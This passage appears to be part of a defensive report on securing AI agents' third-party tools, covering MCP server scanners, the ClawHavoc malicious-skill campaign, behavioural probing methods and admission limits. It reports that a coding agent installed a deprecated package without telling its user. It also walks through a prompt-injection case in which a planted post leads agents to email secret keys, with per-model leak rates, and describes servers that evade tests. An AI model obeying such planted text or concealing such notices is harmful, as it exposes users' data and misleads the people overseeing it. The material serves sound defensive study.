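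Even a far better scanner would raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 servers were malicious, and the scanner flagged 80% of those and 5% of the benign ones, it would flag 80 malicious servers and 495 benign ones. A flagged server would therefore have about a 14% chance of being malicious. That is high enough to justify human review, but automatic blocking would shut out about six benign servers for each malicious one.

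### False alarms and missed attacks

Many false alarms come from features that a tool is supposed to have. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) scanned 433 tools on 33 local servers for suspicious patterns and judged six of the 27 detections to be genuine concerns. Nine of the 27 came from a server for testing web pages, which the scanner flagged for taking screenshots and running JavaScript. In eight, the scanner mistook ordinary guidance about which function to call first for prompt injection.

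Text that looks like a password causes similar trouble, because it may be a placeholder in an example. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these mistakes by sending requests to the running server and looking for evidence that a suspected flaw is real. It found 523 problems on 326 real servers.

A language model's review of the code isn't conclusive either. For Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini searched MCP servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed obvious hallucinations and kept more than 15,000. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and accepted only 438.

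Scanners also miss attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners, mcp-scan and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, and judged both to have limited effectiveness. In a test with 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, mcp-scan detected four servers, all with poisoned descriptions.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that Cisco's MCP scanner flagged 15.9% of sessions in which a tampered server did harm and 16.3% of other sessions. The likelihood ratio is slightly below 1, so the flags were about as useful as random ones. The scanner ran offline with only its built-in text rules. It checked each server's list of tools but not its code, and some of the attacks changed only the code.

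A registry can at least measure its scanner's accuracy before relying on it. For the census in *Same Name, Different Server*, a reviewer read 294 of the scanner's findings, 42 from each of seven classes, and 120 files in which it had found nothing. The reviewer counted undecidable cases against the scanner and judged the classes in mixed order to keep standards from drifting. One person did all the labelling, so the results depend on that person's judgement.

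How a registry displays its results also matters. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes MCP Observatory, Schipper's own index of 74,101 servers. His scanner puts 63% of them in its lowest risk band, far from the 96.89% in the July study. More than half of its 45,525 safety findings are instances of a single code pattern of the lowest severity, so the number of findings is a poor measure of danger.

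Schipper objects that dashboards usually show the same green mark whether a scanner found nothing or never looked. His index labels 1,944 servers "insufficient evidence" because the scanner had not read their source and they would otherwise have received a good grade. Grades also go out of date. The servers in his index issued an average of 3,657 releases a day, and 20,417 grades were stale on 6 September, when he took his figures. *Exposed by Design* (2026), based on four searches for internet-facing MCP servers in July, also describes them as short-lived services. A registry that shows a grade should show which version it scanned and when.

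### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own machines, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills* reports that attackers began uploading malware to ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, and counts more than 230 malicious packages on ClawHub and GitHub by 1 February.

Koi Security, which discovered the postmark-mcp attack, audited all 2,857 skills on the site with the help of an OpenClaw bot and found 341 malicious ones (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi named the main campaign ClawHavoc. *ClawHavoc*, a report from the security company Antiy, dates the discovery to 1 February.

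Koi's examples of disguised skills include solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro. Others imitated finance and productivity tools, according to CyberInsider's *341 OpenClaw skills distribute macOS malware via ClickFix instructions*. The instructions in 335 of the skills listed a fake prerequisite that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, explains that an installed skill can use the agent's own access to files, the command line and stored passwords. It therefore doesn't need to exploit a software flaw to steal data.

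According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the count had risen by 5 February to at least 1,184 malicious skills, which Antiy traced to twelve accounts. One account had published 677 of them. The skills collected saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys for servers and language models.

OpenClaw's creator first responded by letting users report skills. That was quick to build, but victims have to notice a theft before they can report it. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reported that many of the malicious skills were still available after the first removals. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and found the same ones republished under new names and authors.

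Later studies found malicious skills to be much rarer:

| Source | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security's audit, February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 30,228 | 48 | 0.16% |
| Koc and Paz | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) counts only skills that its detector flagged and the researchers then confirmed, so the true number was probably higher. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports the marketplace's own verdicts on the latest public versions, which Koc and Paz warn do not estimate how common malicious skills are. Even so, the fall from 12% suggests that removals and the arrival of many legitimate skills changed the marketplace substantially.

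By June, ClawHub was combining evidence from three scanners: VirusTotal, which is strongest on known malware in files; a set of fixed rules; and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation and Paz for NVIDIA, so both had an interest in the system, but their results are unflattering. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 0.69% of the whole collection, or about 465 skills. ClawHub finally judged fewer than half that number malicious, so most of the skills that all three flagged did not receive a malicious verdict.

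VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. A marketplace that relied on it alone would have let the other 56 through, which supports Koc and Paz's case for several layers of review. But adding scanners creates disagreements that someone has to resolve. *After the Party* (2026), a later study of ClawHub, found that its three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. None of the three was best at both catching malicious skills and passing harmless ones.

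Scanners also disagree about skills outside ClawHub. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills, about 5,200, but all five flagged only 33. A registry could therefore report anywhere from about 0.1% to 19% of these skills as dangerous, depending on how many scanners it requires to agree.

### Downloads, stars, ratings and account age

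*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the ClawHavoc attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. To publish a skill, they needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. The age requirement delayed them by only a week, since they could wait on all twelve accounts at the same time.

A download count is weak evidence even when nobody has tampered with it. It includes people who deleted the tool after one try, and few people who download a package have read its code. GitHub stars show that people noticed a project, but they didn't predict accurate documentation in the MCPDiFF study.

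Ratings have a different weakness, because users can rate only what they see. The look-alike invoice reader returns correct amounts and due dates, so its customers could sincerely give it five stars while it keeps their invoices. Harrow's users would also be satisfied until a supplier reported a missing payment.

A long record is harder to fake, but a patient attacker can earn one, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did. A publisher's history is most useful if the publisher would lose a lot by abandoning it, and someone with twelve free accounts loses very little when a marketplace closes one.

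Most publishers have little history to judge. *MCP registry census* (2026) counted 15,709 publishers in the official registry on 28 August, and 14,063 of them, about 90%, had registered only one server. A client that required a track record across several tools would reject nearly all of them, including Alice, whose weather tool may be good. Ranking by downloads would also keep her tool near the bottom, where few agents would find it and add to its count.

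A registry can slow attackers in ways that are easier on newcomers, such as limiting how many skills a new account may publish in its first month. Alice, with one tool, would never reach the limit, but the account that uploaded 677 malicious skills would have reached it almost immediately.

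## Testing a tool's behaviour against a trusted record

Reviews and scans can't reach the code on Harrow's remote server, but the client receives the server's answers. If the furniture company had sent Harrow's reader some test invoices in March and kept the results, it could send the same invoices in June and compare the two sets of results.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published ProbeID, a method for testing a tool's behaviour against a trusted record. They tracked the answers of 59 MCP tools over eleven weeks. ProbeID also handles cases where several tools share a name and description and the client has to find the one it approved.

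### How ProbeID works

When someone approves a tool, a program writes test requests, called probes, from the tool's input schema. The probes include extreme values, every option in a fixed list, and calls with and without the optional fields. The program sends the probes to the trusted tool, up to 512 in the main experiment, and stores the answers.

Some parts of an answer change on every call for harmless reasons. ProbeID therefore drops twelve named fields, such as timestamps and request numbers, sorts the rest and rounds decimals to six places. One dropped field is "date", so if an invoice reader returned the due date under that name, the comparison would miss any error in it.

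Before a later call, the client draws a secret random sample of the stored probes and sends it to every candidate. It then measures how far each candidate's answers are from the record:

```
distance between two values  = 0 if equal, 1 if not
distance between two answers = average over their fields
                               (a missing field counts as 1)
distance of a candidate      = average over the m probes
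```

Differences in error status, or in state changes the client can observe, also add to the distance. The client accepts the nearest candidate unless its distance exceeds a set limit or a second candidate is almost as near. In either case the client abstains, and a person or another method has to decide. If there is only one candidate, for instance because an intruder has taken over the original server, only the limit applies.

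Suppose Harrow's reader returns four fields, and a tenth of 512 test invoices are large enough for the intruder's code to swap the bank account. On those invoices one of the four fields is wrong, which gives a distance of 0.25, so the average over all 512 is 0.025. In the main experiment the limit for a consistent tool with 512 probes was 0.06, so the client would accept the compromised server. A cruder comparison, which scores 1 whenever any part of an answer differs, would give an average of 0.10, and the client would refuse the server. If none of the test invoices is large enough to trigger the swap, both distances are zero, however often the client repeats the test.

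### How many probes it takes

Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is the right tool with probability at least 1 − δ if

```
m > (2 / γ²) × ln(2(n + k) / δ)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | The number of probes, each of which goes to every candidate |
| γ | The margin: the smallest amount by which a wrong candidate's expected distance exceeds the right tool's |
| n | The number of tools in the registry before any squatters arrive |
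| k | The number of squatters, so that n + k is the largest possible number of candidates |
| δ | The highest acceptable probability of choosing a wrong tool |
| ln | The natural logarithm |

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. For one candidate, the chance that the measured distance is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The chance that at least one candidate's distance is off by that much is at most n + k times this bound. If every measurement is within γ/2 of its true value, the right tool must have the smallest measured distance. Setting ε to γ/2 and the bound for all candidates to δ gives the formula.

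For a margin of 0.2 and an error limit of 0.05:

```
10 candidates:   50 × ln(400)  = 299.6, so 300 probes
100 candidates:  50 × ln(4000) = 414.7, so 415 probes
```

Testing ten times as many candidates takes only 38% more probes, but every candidate must answer each probe, so the total rises from 3,000 calls to 41,500. The margin affects the number of probes more than the number of candidates does. At a margin of 0.1, ten candidates need 1,199 probes.

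The formula applies to a client that always picks the nearest candidate. A client that may abstain needs about four times as many probes before it is guaranteed in theory to name the right tool. Its error limit is also a share of all checks, including those where it abstains, so if it reached a decision in only a fifth of checks, up to a quarter of those decisions could be wrong at δ = 0.05.

The guarantee also requires that the right tool be among the candidates, that the client draw its probes at random, and that one answer not affect the next. It doesn't cover differences that the probes don't reach.

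### Results on copied descriptions

To test whether ProbeID could pick the right tool from look-alikes, Chen and colleagues took stored answers from real online services and invented squatters for each tool. The squatters copied the tool's description but changed values in the answers or left out a field. With eight squatters per tool and at most 12 probes, ProbeID chose correctly in 95.6% of 450 cases. Because the descriptions were identical, three programs that choose by description were right only about 11% of the time, which is chance among nine candidates.

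In all 20 cases that ProbeID missed, a squatter had matched the real tool on every available probe. But the 95.6% score comes from forcing ProbeID to make a choice in every case. When the researchers rescored the same 450 cases with limits modelled on the theory, ProbeID decided only 69, all correctly.

ProbeID's distance formula also mattered less than the record itself. The researchers compared several ways to score the answers on a larger set of cases, with four squatters per tool. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

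| Comparison | Stored answers | With ten extra fields that change on every call | With 20% of values randomly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeID's distance | 95.2 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
| Exact equality | 95.2 | 8.3 | 64.1 |
| MMD, which compares whole sets of answers | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Type and length of the answer only | 92.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

When a tool's answers are stable, checking for an exact match works as well as ProbeID's distance measure. Comparing only the type and length of the answers works nearly as well, so these squatters were easy to tell from the real tools. Exact matching fails when answers contain changing fields that ProbeID doesn't know to drop, and MMD handles altered values best.

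### Protecting an agent

A more realistic experiment used 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, an agent benchmark, with four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced each server with an altered one under the same name. Afterwards, they repeated the agent's calls on the original servers to find the wrong answers.

| | No check | ProbeID, up to 512 probes | Equality, up to 32 probes |
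|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with a wrong answer | 93 | 20 | 22 |
| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 | 84 |
| Probe calls | 0 | 126,428 | 8,412 |

Neither check refused a call when the original servers were in place. The equality check gave similar protection with about a fifteenth of the probe calls, though the researchers chose its settings after seeing earlier results. The benchmark scored every task as a success with or without the altered servers, so a company that judged its agent by completed tasks would not have noticed the alterations.

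Two altered tools always passed, and they account for all the wrong answers that remained under ProbeID. The first calculates a property of a stored table of numbers. Its probes named tables that nobody had created, so the original and altered versions both returned a message that the table didn't exist. The second converts lists of measurements. The program could write only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that the attacker had changed. An altered invoice reader could pass as the first tool did if its probes named files that don't exist.

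Rare changes are also hard to catch. In a later study, the researchers set their rules and the altered behaviour before recording any answers. Behaviour altered on one input in twenty got past ProbeID on 14 of 22 tools that ran locally, even with 512 probes. A stricter limit, which the researchers added after seeing this result, caught those alterations. It also rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer, such as a new field or a reworded error message. Someone would then have to decide whether the change was legitimate and make a new record.

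The equality check did less well on the real tools from the eleven-week study. When the researchers applied it to the final set of answers, using up to 32 probes per tool, it refused only three of the seven tools that had changed despite version pins. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe, too few to set a useful limit. Sixteen of the 59 tools had given varying answers to identical requests from the start, and ten of the 35 consistent ones had returned only errors. Another tool's answer changed because a folder on the researchers' machine had been renamed, so even a real difference may not come from the server.

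### Learning what is normal during use

A client can also build its record from ordinary calls. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, study servers that answer honestly for a while and then begin to alter their answers. Their defence, SHIELD, treats the early answers in a session as its baseline and checks later ones in three steps:

1. It looks for missing data, such as an empty list where earlier answers had results.
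2. It compares numbers, fields and record counts with their earlier ranges.
3. It asks a language model whether the answer is plausible, given an earlier answer and the task.

In tests with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time without SHIELD and 42.7% with it. Agents were much more likely to believe false data than to obey instructions to reveal secrets. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to the trust that builds up in the honest phase, but their results don't include a comparison with attacks that start at the first call.

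SHIELD's protection varied greatly by type of attack. Attacks that reversed the meaning of an answer succeeded 87.9% of the time without SHIELD and 38.3% with it. The success rate of "entity spoofing", in which a server returns genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price, fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%. Harrow's swapped bank account would look much the same, because it is a valid number in the right field but belongs to the wrong person. Attacks that withheld data succeeded almost every time, but that figure somewhat understates SHIELD's protection, because SHIELD can detect the missing data and stop the agent even though it can't supply the data.

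SHIELD also flagged 7.7% of honest answers. At that rate, an honest session of 15 calls would produce about one false alarm on average.

Unlike ProbeID, SHIELD needs no record from an earlier approval and no extra calls to the tool. But if a server cheats from the first call, its cheating becomes part of the baseline, and a server that changes its answers gradually may stay within the normal range. An agent that calls an invoice reader only once never builds a baseline. The tests covered only tasks that mostly retrieve information, so they don't show how well SHIELD would work for payments.

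### Testing a tool against its own description

When a client first encounters a tool, it could check the tool's behaviour against the tool's own description. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write mock calls from each tool's name, description and schema, without any of the user's data. The client sends a sample of them, and a model judges whether each result is malicious or contradicts the description. If too many results fail, the client rejects the server.

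In tests with 76 malicious servers and six models, agents resisted 10.05% of attacks without MCPShield and 95.30% with it. The 95.30% figure is for the whole system, which also isolates the tool while it runs and reviews past calls for changes. The researchers assume that the client runs the server itself and can therefore watch which files the tool opens. If the server were remote, the client would have to judge the tool by little more than its answers.

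A tool's publisher also writes the description the tool is tested against, so a vague description rules out very little, and a dishonest publisher can describe a harmful feature openly. A mismatch often has an innocent cause. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compared the declared behaviour of skills with what their code and instructions do. It found mismatches in 80.0% of 49,943 skills and attributed 81.1% of the mismatches to oversight by developers, so a client that rejected every mismatch would reject most honest skills.

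For some tools, the client can write a better test itself. The furniture company could make up an invoice, including the supplier and account number, so it would know the right answer without a record or a description. This test would expose an invoice reader that makes basic mistakes, but it would expose Harrow's intruder only if the invoice happened to be large enough.

### When correct answers prove little

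When the accounting agent first finds Northfield's reader, it has no trusted record of how the tool behaves. A registry could make one and test the tool for its users, but they would then depend on the registry being honest and on the tool having been sound when the record was made. A record made after the break-in at Harrow would list the intruder's answers as correct. The agent also has little time for testing during a task. Checking one online weather tool with 96 probes took about 4.2 minutes, although a version of ProbeID that stops once the result is clear often needs far fewer probes.

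A dishonest server can also try to recognise tests. If it answers 90% of inputs correctly and doesn't know which probes are coming, it will pass a check of eight random probes about 43% of the time, and a check of 32 about 3% of the time. If the client always sends the same probes, the server can learn them and answer them correctly. In the MCP-Bench experiment, ProbeID sent its whole stored set at each check, so a remote server could log the probes. Chen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such an attacker.

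Automatically written probes may not look like real requests because they use extreme values and invented names. MCPShield also sends its mock calls with a flag that identifies them as mock. If the server's code can read that flag, a malicious server can behave well until the real call.

A tool can steal data without changing its answers. The look-alike invoice reader returns the right amounts and keeps a copy of every file, so its distance from Northfield's record would be zero. ProbeID would abstain if the look-alike and Northfield's server were both candidates, but it would accept the look-alike if it had replaced Northfield's server.

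In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a similar attack into a signed tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool keeps a file from an earlier call, such as a salary sheet, and adds it to its next request to an outside text-recognition service it is allowed to contact. It still does its advertised job, so it passes functional tests. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the addresses a tool can contact, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed this leak in every trial.

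Testing a tool that changes things can do harm. Five hundred probes of a payment tool could make five hundred payments, and a probe of a tool that deletes files could delete one. Chen and colleagues tested such tools only in copies they could reset. Resetting also kept the results meaningful. In one experiment, a tool added to a running total at each call, so even the original tool no longer matched its own record, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. With a fresh copy for each set of probes, ProbeID identified the right tool every time.

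A client can't make a fresh copy of a payment service that runs on someone else's machine. The publisher can offer a test mode that moves no money, but its server can then distinguish test requests from real ones.

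## Deciding whether to connect and limiting what a tool can do

A client can check every signal about the look-alike invoice reader and still not detect that it keeps copies. The client must then do without the tool or connect and accept some risk, which it can reduce by limiting how much a dishonest tool could take or change. Admission means deciding, before the first call, whether an agent may use a capability and under what limits.

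### A procedure for admission

The client can make the decision in five steps, using ordinary code that the model can't change:

1. Check the signals. The client verifies the publisher's domain and any signature, looks up the tool's status in the registry, and searches the company's own records for the publisher.
2. Classify the data and the action. A city name is public and a supplier's invoice is confidential. A wrong payment is much harder to undo than a wrong weather report.
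3. Grant the narrowest permissions that still let the agent finish the task.
4. Pin whatever the client can record, such as a hash of the tool's definition and the publisher's public key.
5. Set an expiry date, after which calls stop until someone has reviewed the tool again.

Amazon Web Services' guidance *Secure agent tool usage* includes most of these elements. It allows agents to use a tool only after a documented security review, and calls for a record of the tool's pinned version, its data classification and the date the review expires.

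Suppose an employee of the furniture company reviewed Harrow's reader two weeks ago, a week before the intruder took over the server. The client stored this record:

```yaml
capability:  urn:air:harrow.example:finance:invoice-reader
functions:   [read_invoice]
data:        supplier invoices without a confidentiality clause
limits:      1 file per call, 20 files per day
credentials: none
pinned:      hash of the definition, publisher's public key
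on_result:   hold payment if the bank account differs from our supplier file
expires:     30 days after approval
```

Now the accounting agent's search returns the three invoice readers.

| Step | Northfield | Look-alike | Harrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Valid domain, but no record at the company | Valid domain, but no record at the company | Valid domain, approved two weeks ago |
| Data and action | Confidential invoices, and bank details that lead to payments | The same | The same |
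| Decision | Hold for a person to review | Hold for a person to review | Connect within the stored limits |

The procedure delays the honest firm, keeps out the impostor for now, and connects to the server that is stealing money. The client has followed its rules, because everything it can read about Harrow is true. The outcome now depends on the limits. The table shows what each limit would do if all the signals had misled the company and it had approved the look-alike on the same terms.

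| Limit | Harm it prevents | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No invoices with a confidentiality clause | The look-alike never receives prices that a contract protects | It keeps copies of the other invoices |
| 20 files a day for 30 days | The look-alike can't collect the whole archive | It can still collect 20 × 30 = 600 invoices |
| No credentials | Neither server can log in to the company's email or bank | Both can misuse the invoices they receive |
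| Hash of the definition | Harrow's intruder can't add a request for other files to the description | The intruder can still change the answers |
| Payment held if the bank account is new | The company doesn't pay the intruder | A first invoice from a new supplier has no earlier account to compare |

The payment check is probably the most valuable of these limits because it works without any information about the tool. It also catches mistakes, such as a misread digit, by a tool that isn't malicious. For a new supplier, an employee can confirm the account by phone, using a number that didn't come from the invoice.

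### Why the model can't enforce the rules

A company could write the same rules into the model's instructions, but the model might not follow them. Security researchers at Glow Labs read transcripts of real sessions in which a coding agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server, meaning one that its developers no longer supported. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from its training data in 98% of those sessions. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow studied only sessions that involved an abandoned server, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often agents choose one.

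In one session, the agent looked up a package on npm and received the notice "This package is deprecated." It installed the package anyway and never told the user. Nothing outside the model acted on the notice, but a client could apply a fixed rule that refuses every package npm marks as deprecated.

That rule alone would miss some abandoned servers. Glow found a serious flaw in the old reference server for Puppeteer, a program that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can start any program on the user's machine, although the user approved only web browsing. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaw. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. They said only that they would look into marking its npm package as deprecated. A client should therefore also check whether a package's repository is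 still active.

Other security software may not detect such an installation. The agent starts the server with npx, an npm command that can download and run a package in one step, so the server never appears in a project's list of dependencies. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, recommends pre-execution hooks, which let a company run its own check before the agent acts. Many clients already support these hooks.

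Microsoft tested written rules more directly. It gave agents 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, with safety instructions but no outside enforcement, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. Microsoft ran the test internally and published it to introduce its own enforcement software, which is a reason for some caution about the exact rate. The result is still consistent with Shaikh and Montaruli's finding that a model can describe a prompt injection and then make the harmful call.

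### Starting a local server already runs code

Limits on tool calls can't prevent damage that a malicious server does when it starts. A client normally starts a local MCP server by running a command from a settings file, then exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (STDIO), so the server's code is running before the client sees any tool description.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this as a critical vulnerability in Anthropic's official MCP software kits. The kits pass the command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the command still runs, and the user sees an error message only afterwards. OX estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable and reported running commands on six companies' live services.

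Anthropic declined to change the design. It told OX, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability," as quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. It reasoned that the user has to permit the change to the settings file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters, and said that developers are responsible for securing their own code.

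Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, accepts OX's findings but disputes how OX presents them. Hirschberg, who co-founded the security company ARMO, points out that Git, npm, Jupyter and many other developer tools also run commands from files. Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each MCP server and then need a restart, a stronger safeguard than some of those tools have. He prefers the approach of direnv, a program that stores a hash of the approved file and asks for approval again after any edit.

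Hirschberg seems right that the design isn't unique to MCP. But Anthropic's defence relies on a person reading the command and being able to refuse it, and a client that finds and starts a server during a task may do so without that review. Hirschberg himself warns that a prompt injection can now lead agents to write these settings files. OX reported a case in the coding assistant Windsurf in which planted text caused code to run on the machine without any action by the user.

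OX wants the software kits to accept only commands from a fixed list. Such a list has to be very specific, because allowing npx in effect allows any package npx can download. OX got past the list in the agent framework Upsonic by passing arguments to npx and npm. An admission record for a local server should therefore give the exact package, version and hash. The client should also start the server inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, because restrictions applied after the first tool call would not limit what the start-up code does.

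### Harmless tools that combine into a leak

An agent can leak data even if every tool it uses is honest. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can search social media, read local files and send email. An attacker publishes a post that tells any AI assistant to read a settings file and email it to an address for a "security audit". When the user asks for recent posts on the same topic, the search tool returns the attacker's post. The agent reads the file, which contains secret keys, and emails it to the attacker.

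The attack needs one tool of each kind:

| What the tool does | Example | Tools found |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in text that an attacker could have written | Fetches a web page | 487 |
| Reads private data | Opens a local file | 406 |
| Sends data to an outside destination | Sends an email | 190 |

Zhao and colleagues collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. A language model and three human reviewers used the tools' descriptions to identify 5,666 as potentially risky. Tests in a real client confirmed that 1,062 of these, or 8.7% of all the tools collected, had at least one of the three abilities. Those 1,062 tools came from 370 servers, about 27% of the total.

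Only two tools had all three abilities, so a reviewer who examined tools one at a time would find little to reject. But choosing one tool from each row gives about 37.6 million combinations (487 × 406 × 190). Nobody could review them all, though many would be useless to an attacker.

The researchers built ten combinations of popular tools and tried each ten times in Cursor with approval requests switched off. Nine leaked private data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 attempts. The combination of a web page reader, a file reader and Gmail leaked data in eight of its ten attempts. The only combination that never leaked data would have had to publish work plans as the name of a music collection, and the attack probably failed because the tools had so little to do with each other.

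They then tested that web, file and Gmail combination with several models in five clients, using three versions of the planted text. The totals below combine their results.

| Model | Leaks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 60 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The two zeros are encouraging, but the attacker used the same three texts against every model without adapting them. The client can also matter, since nine of GPT-4.1's 12 leaks happened in Codex.

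A client can enforce a rule about the combination without judging whether any text is malicious:

```
hold an outgoing call if
  the session has read text from an outside source, and
  the session has read private data, and
  the destination is not approved for that data
```

A newly discovered tool always meets the first condition, because its description and answers come from a stranger. The accounting agent would meet the second as soon as it opened the supplier file. To avoid constant interruptions, the client could use a separate session to read invoices, with no access to email or other files, and have it pass on only an amount, a date and an account number. The client would check the format of each so that none could contain a sentence of instructions. The account number could still be wrong, so the payment check would remain necessary.

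Zhao and colleagues also recommend separating outside text from instructions, restricting permissions and monitoring sequences of calls, but they did not measure how well these defences work.

### Limits on each call

Isolation limits the harm a local tool can do. Northfield's npm package could run in a sandbox with access to one folder of invoices and no network connection. A malicious version of the package could then not send the invoices out directly. Its output could still contain instructions that lead the agent to send them with another tool, so the rule about combinations still matters.

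A network allowlist restricts which addresses a program can contact. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends a filtering proxy that permits only specific web addresses and methods of access. This blocks data sent directly to an attacker's server, but not data sent through a permitted service, as Aun and colleagues showed with their signed document reader. An agent can use a remote invoice reader only if the reader is on the allowlist, and the allowlist can't stop the reader's publisher from keeping the data the agent sends.

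Credentials can be narrow and short-lived. A tool that needs to read one folder can receive a token that works only for that folder and expires in ten minutes, so a thief who found it the next day couldn't use it. The NSA gives the example of a GitHub MCP server with access to all of a user's repositories. A malicious tool could use the server to copy the contents of a private repository into a public one. Software developer Simon Willison, in *My comment on MCP was always a bad idea?*, considers MCP useful partly because it can give an agent access to a service without revealing the key.

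The client can also check each call against the approved definition. For an invoice reader, it would allow a call to read_invoice that contained one PDF but block a call that also contained a list of unpaid bills. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source program in public preview since at least April 2026, applies fixed rules that allow a call, deny it or ask a person. In Microsoft's own tests, applying the rules took less than a millisecond per call, far less time than a model takes to respond. Because the toolkit judged each call separately, it could allow a web search, a file read and an email in turn without detecting that together they leaked data.

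Human approval can catch what fixed rules miss, but people don't always read the requests. Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures published by Anthropic, in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let the agent act without asking. One likely reason is approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless. Some users may instead have learned which tasks are safe, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

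Either way, a company should have its agents ask for approval only for the calls that matter. If the accounting agent asks about every invoice, its user may soon click "yes" without looking. If it asks only when a supplier's bank account has changed, and shows the old and new accounts side by side, the user has a reason to look and enough information to decide.

### Guidance from AWS, Microsoft and the NSA

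| | AWS | Microsoft | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly found tools | Available only after a documented security review | Only from a list of approved publishers and servers | Caution unless the client can verify the tool's origin or check authorisation |
| Changes to tools | Pin the version and set a date for the next review | Review a changed description as strictly as a change to the agent's instructions | Warns that an approved server can often change without a new approval |
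| Private data | Record which class of data a tool may handle | Inspect the arguments of each call for sensitive data | Separate tools by class of data, and prefer a local server for private data |
| Risky actions | Stop for a person | Stop for a person | Treat every call as potentially high-risk and run it in a sandbox |

AWS and Microsoft would both exclude a tool that an agent found seconds earlier, while the NSA does not rule it out entirely. The difference may partly reflect the fact that AWS and Microsoft sell the gateways and monitoring products they recommend, which work best when all traffic passes through a central list.

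AWS describes five levels of maturity, and rules enforced outside the model to check every call appear only at the fourth. That order makes sense for a company with a few tools that its own staff wrote, but the fourth level is too late for a company whose agents call strangers' tools. By then, those agents may have run for months with only the model's judgement to protect the company's files from planted instructions.

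The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, before MCP dropped sessions in July, so some of its criticism of session handling is out of date, but its advice to separate tools by class of data doesn't depend on the protocol version. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* reports that the July release also aligned the protocol more explicitly with common login standards.

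### Agents that run elsewhere

A client can't sandbox another company's agent. AWS warns against treating remote MCP servers like local tools, and remote agents are even harder to control. An MCP server accepts arguments that fit a schema, but a remote agent may accept a request in ordinary language, ask for more information, and pass part of the work to other agents that the client never sees.

The main protection is to send less data. Suppose the accounting agent asks an outside bookkeeping agent to match June's invoices with June's payments. The client can send those invoices instead of giving access to the whole folder. It can also replace suppliers' names with codes and remove their bank accounts, because the matching requires only amounts, dates and invoice numbers. If the bookkeeping agent asks for the full bank statements, the client applies the same data rules to its reply. Otherwise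 the bookkeeping agent could use follow-up requests to obtain data that the admission policy had blocked.

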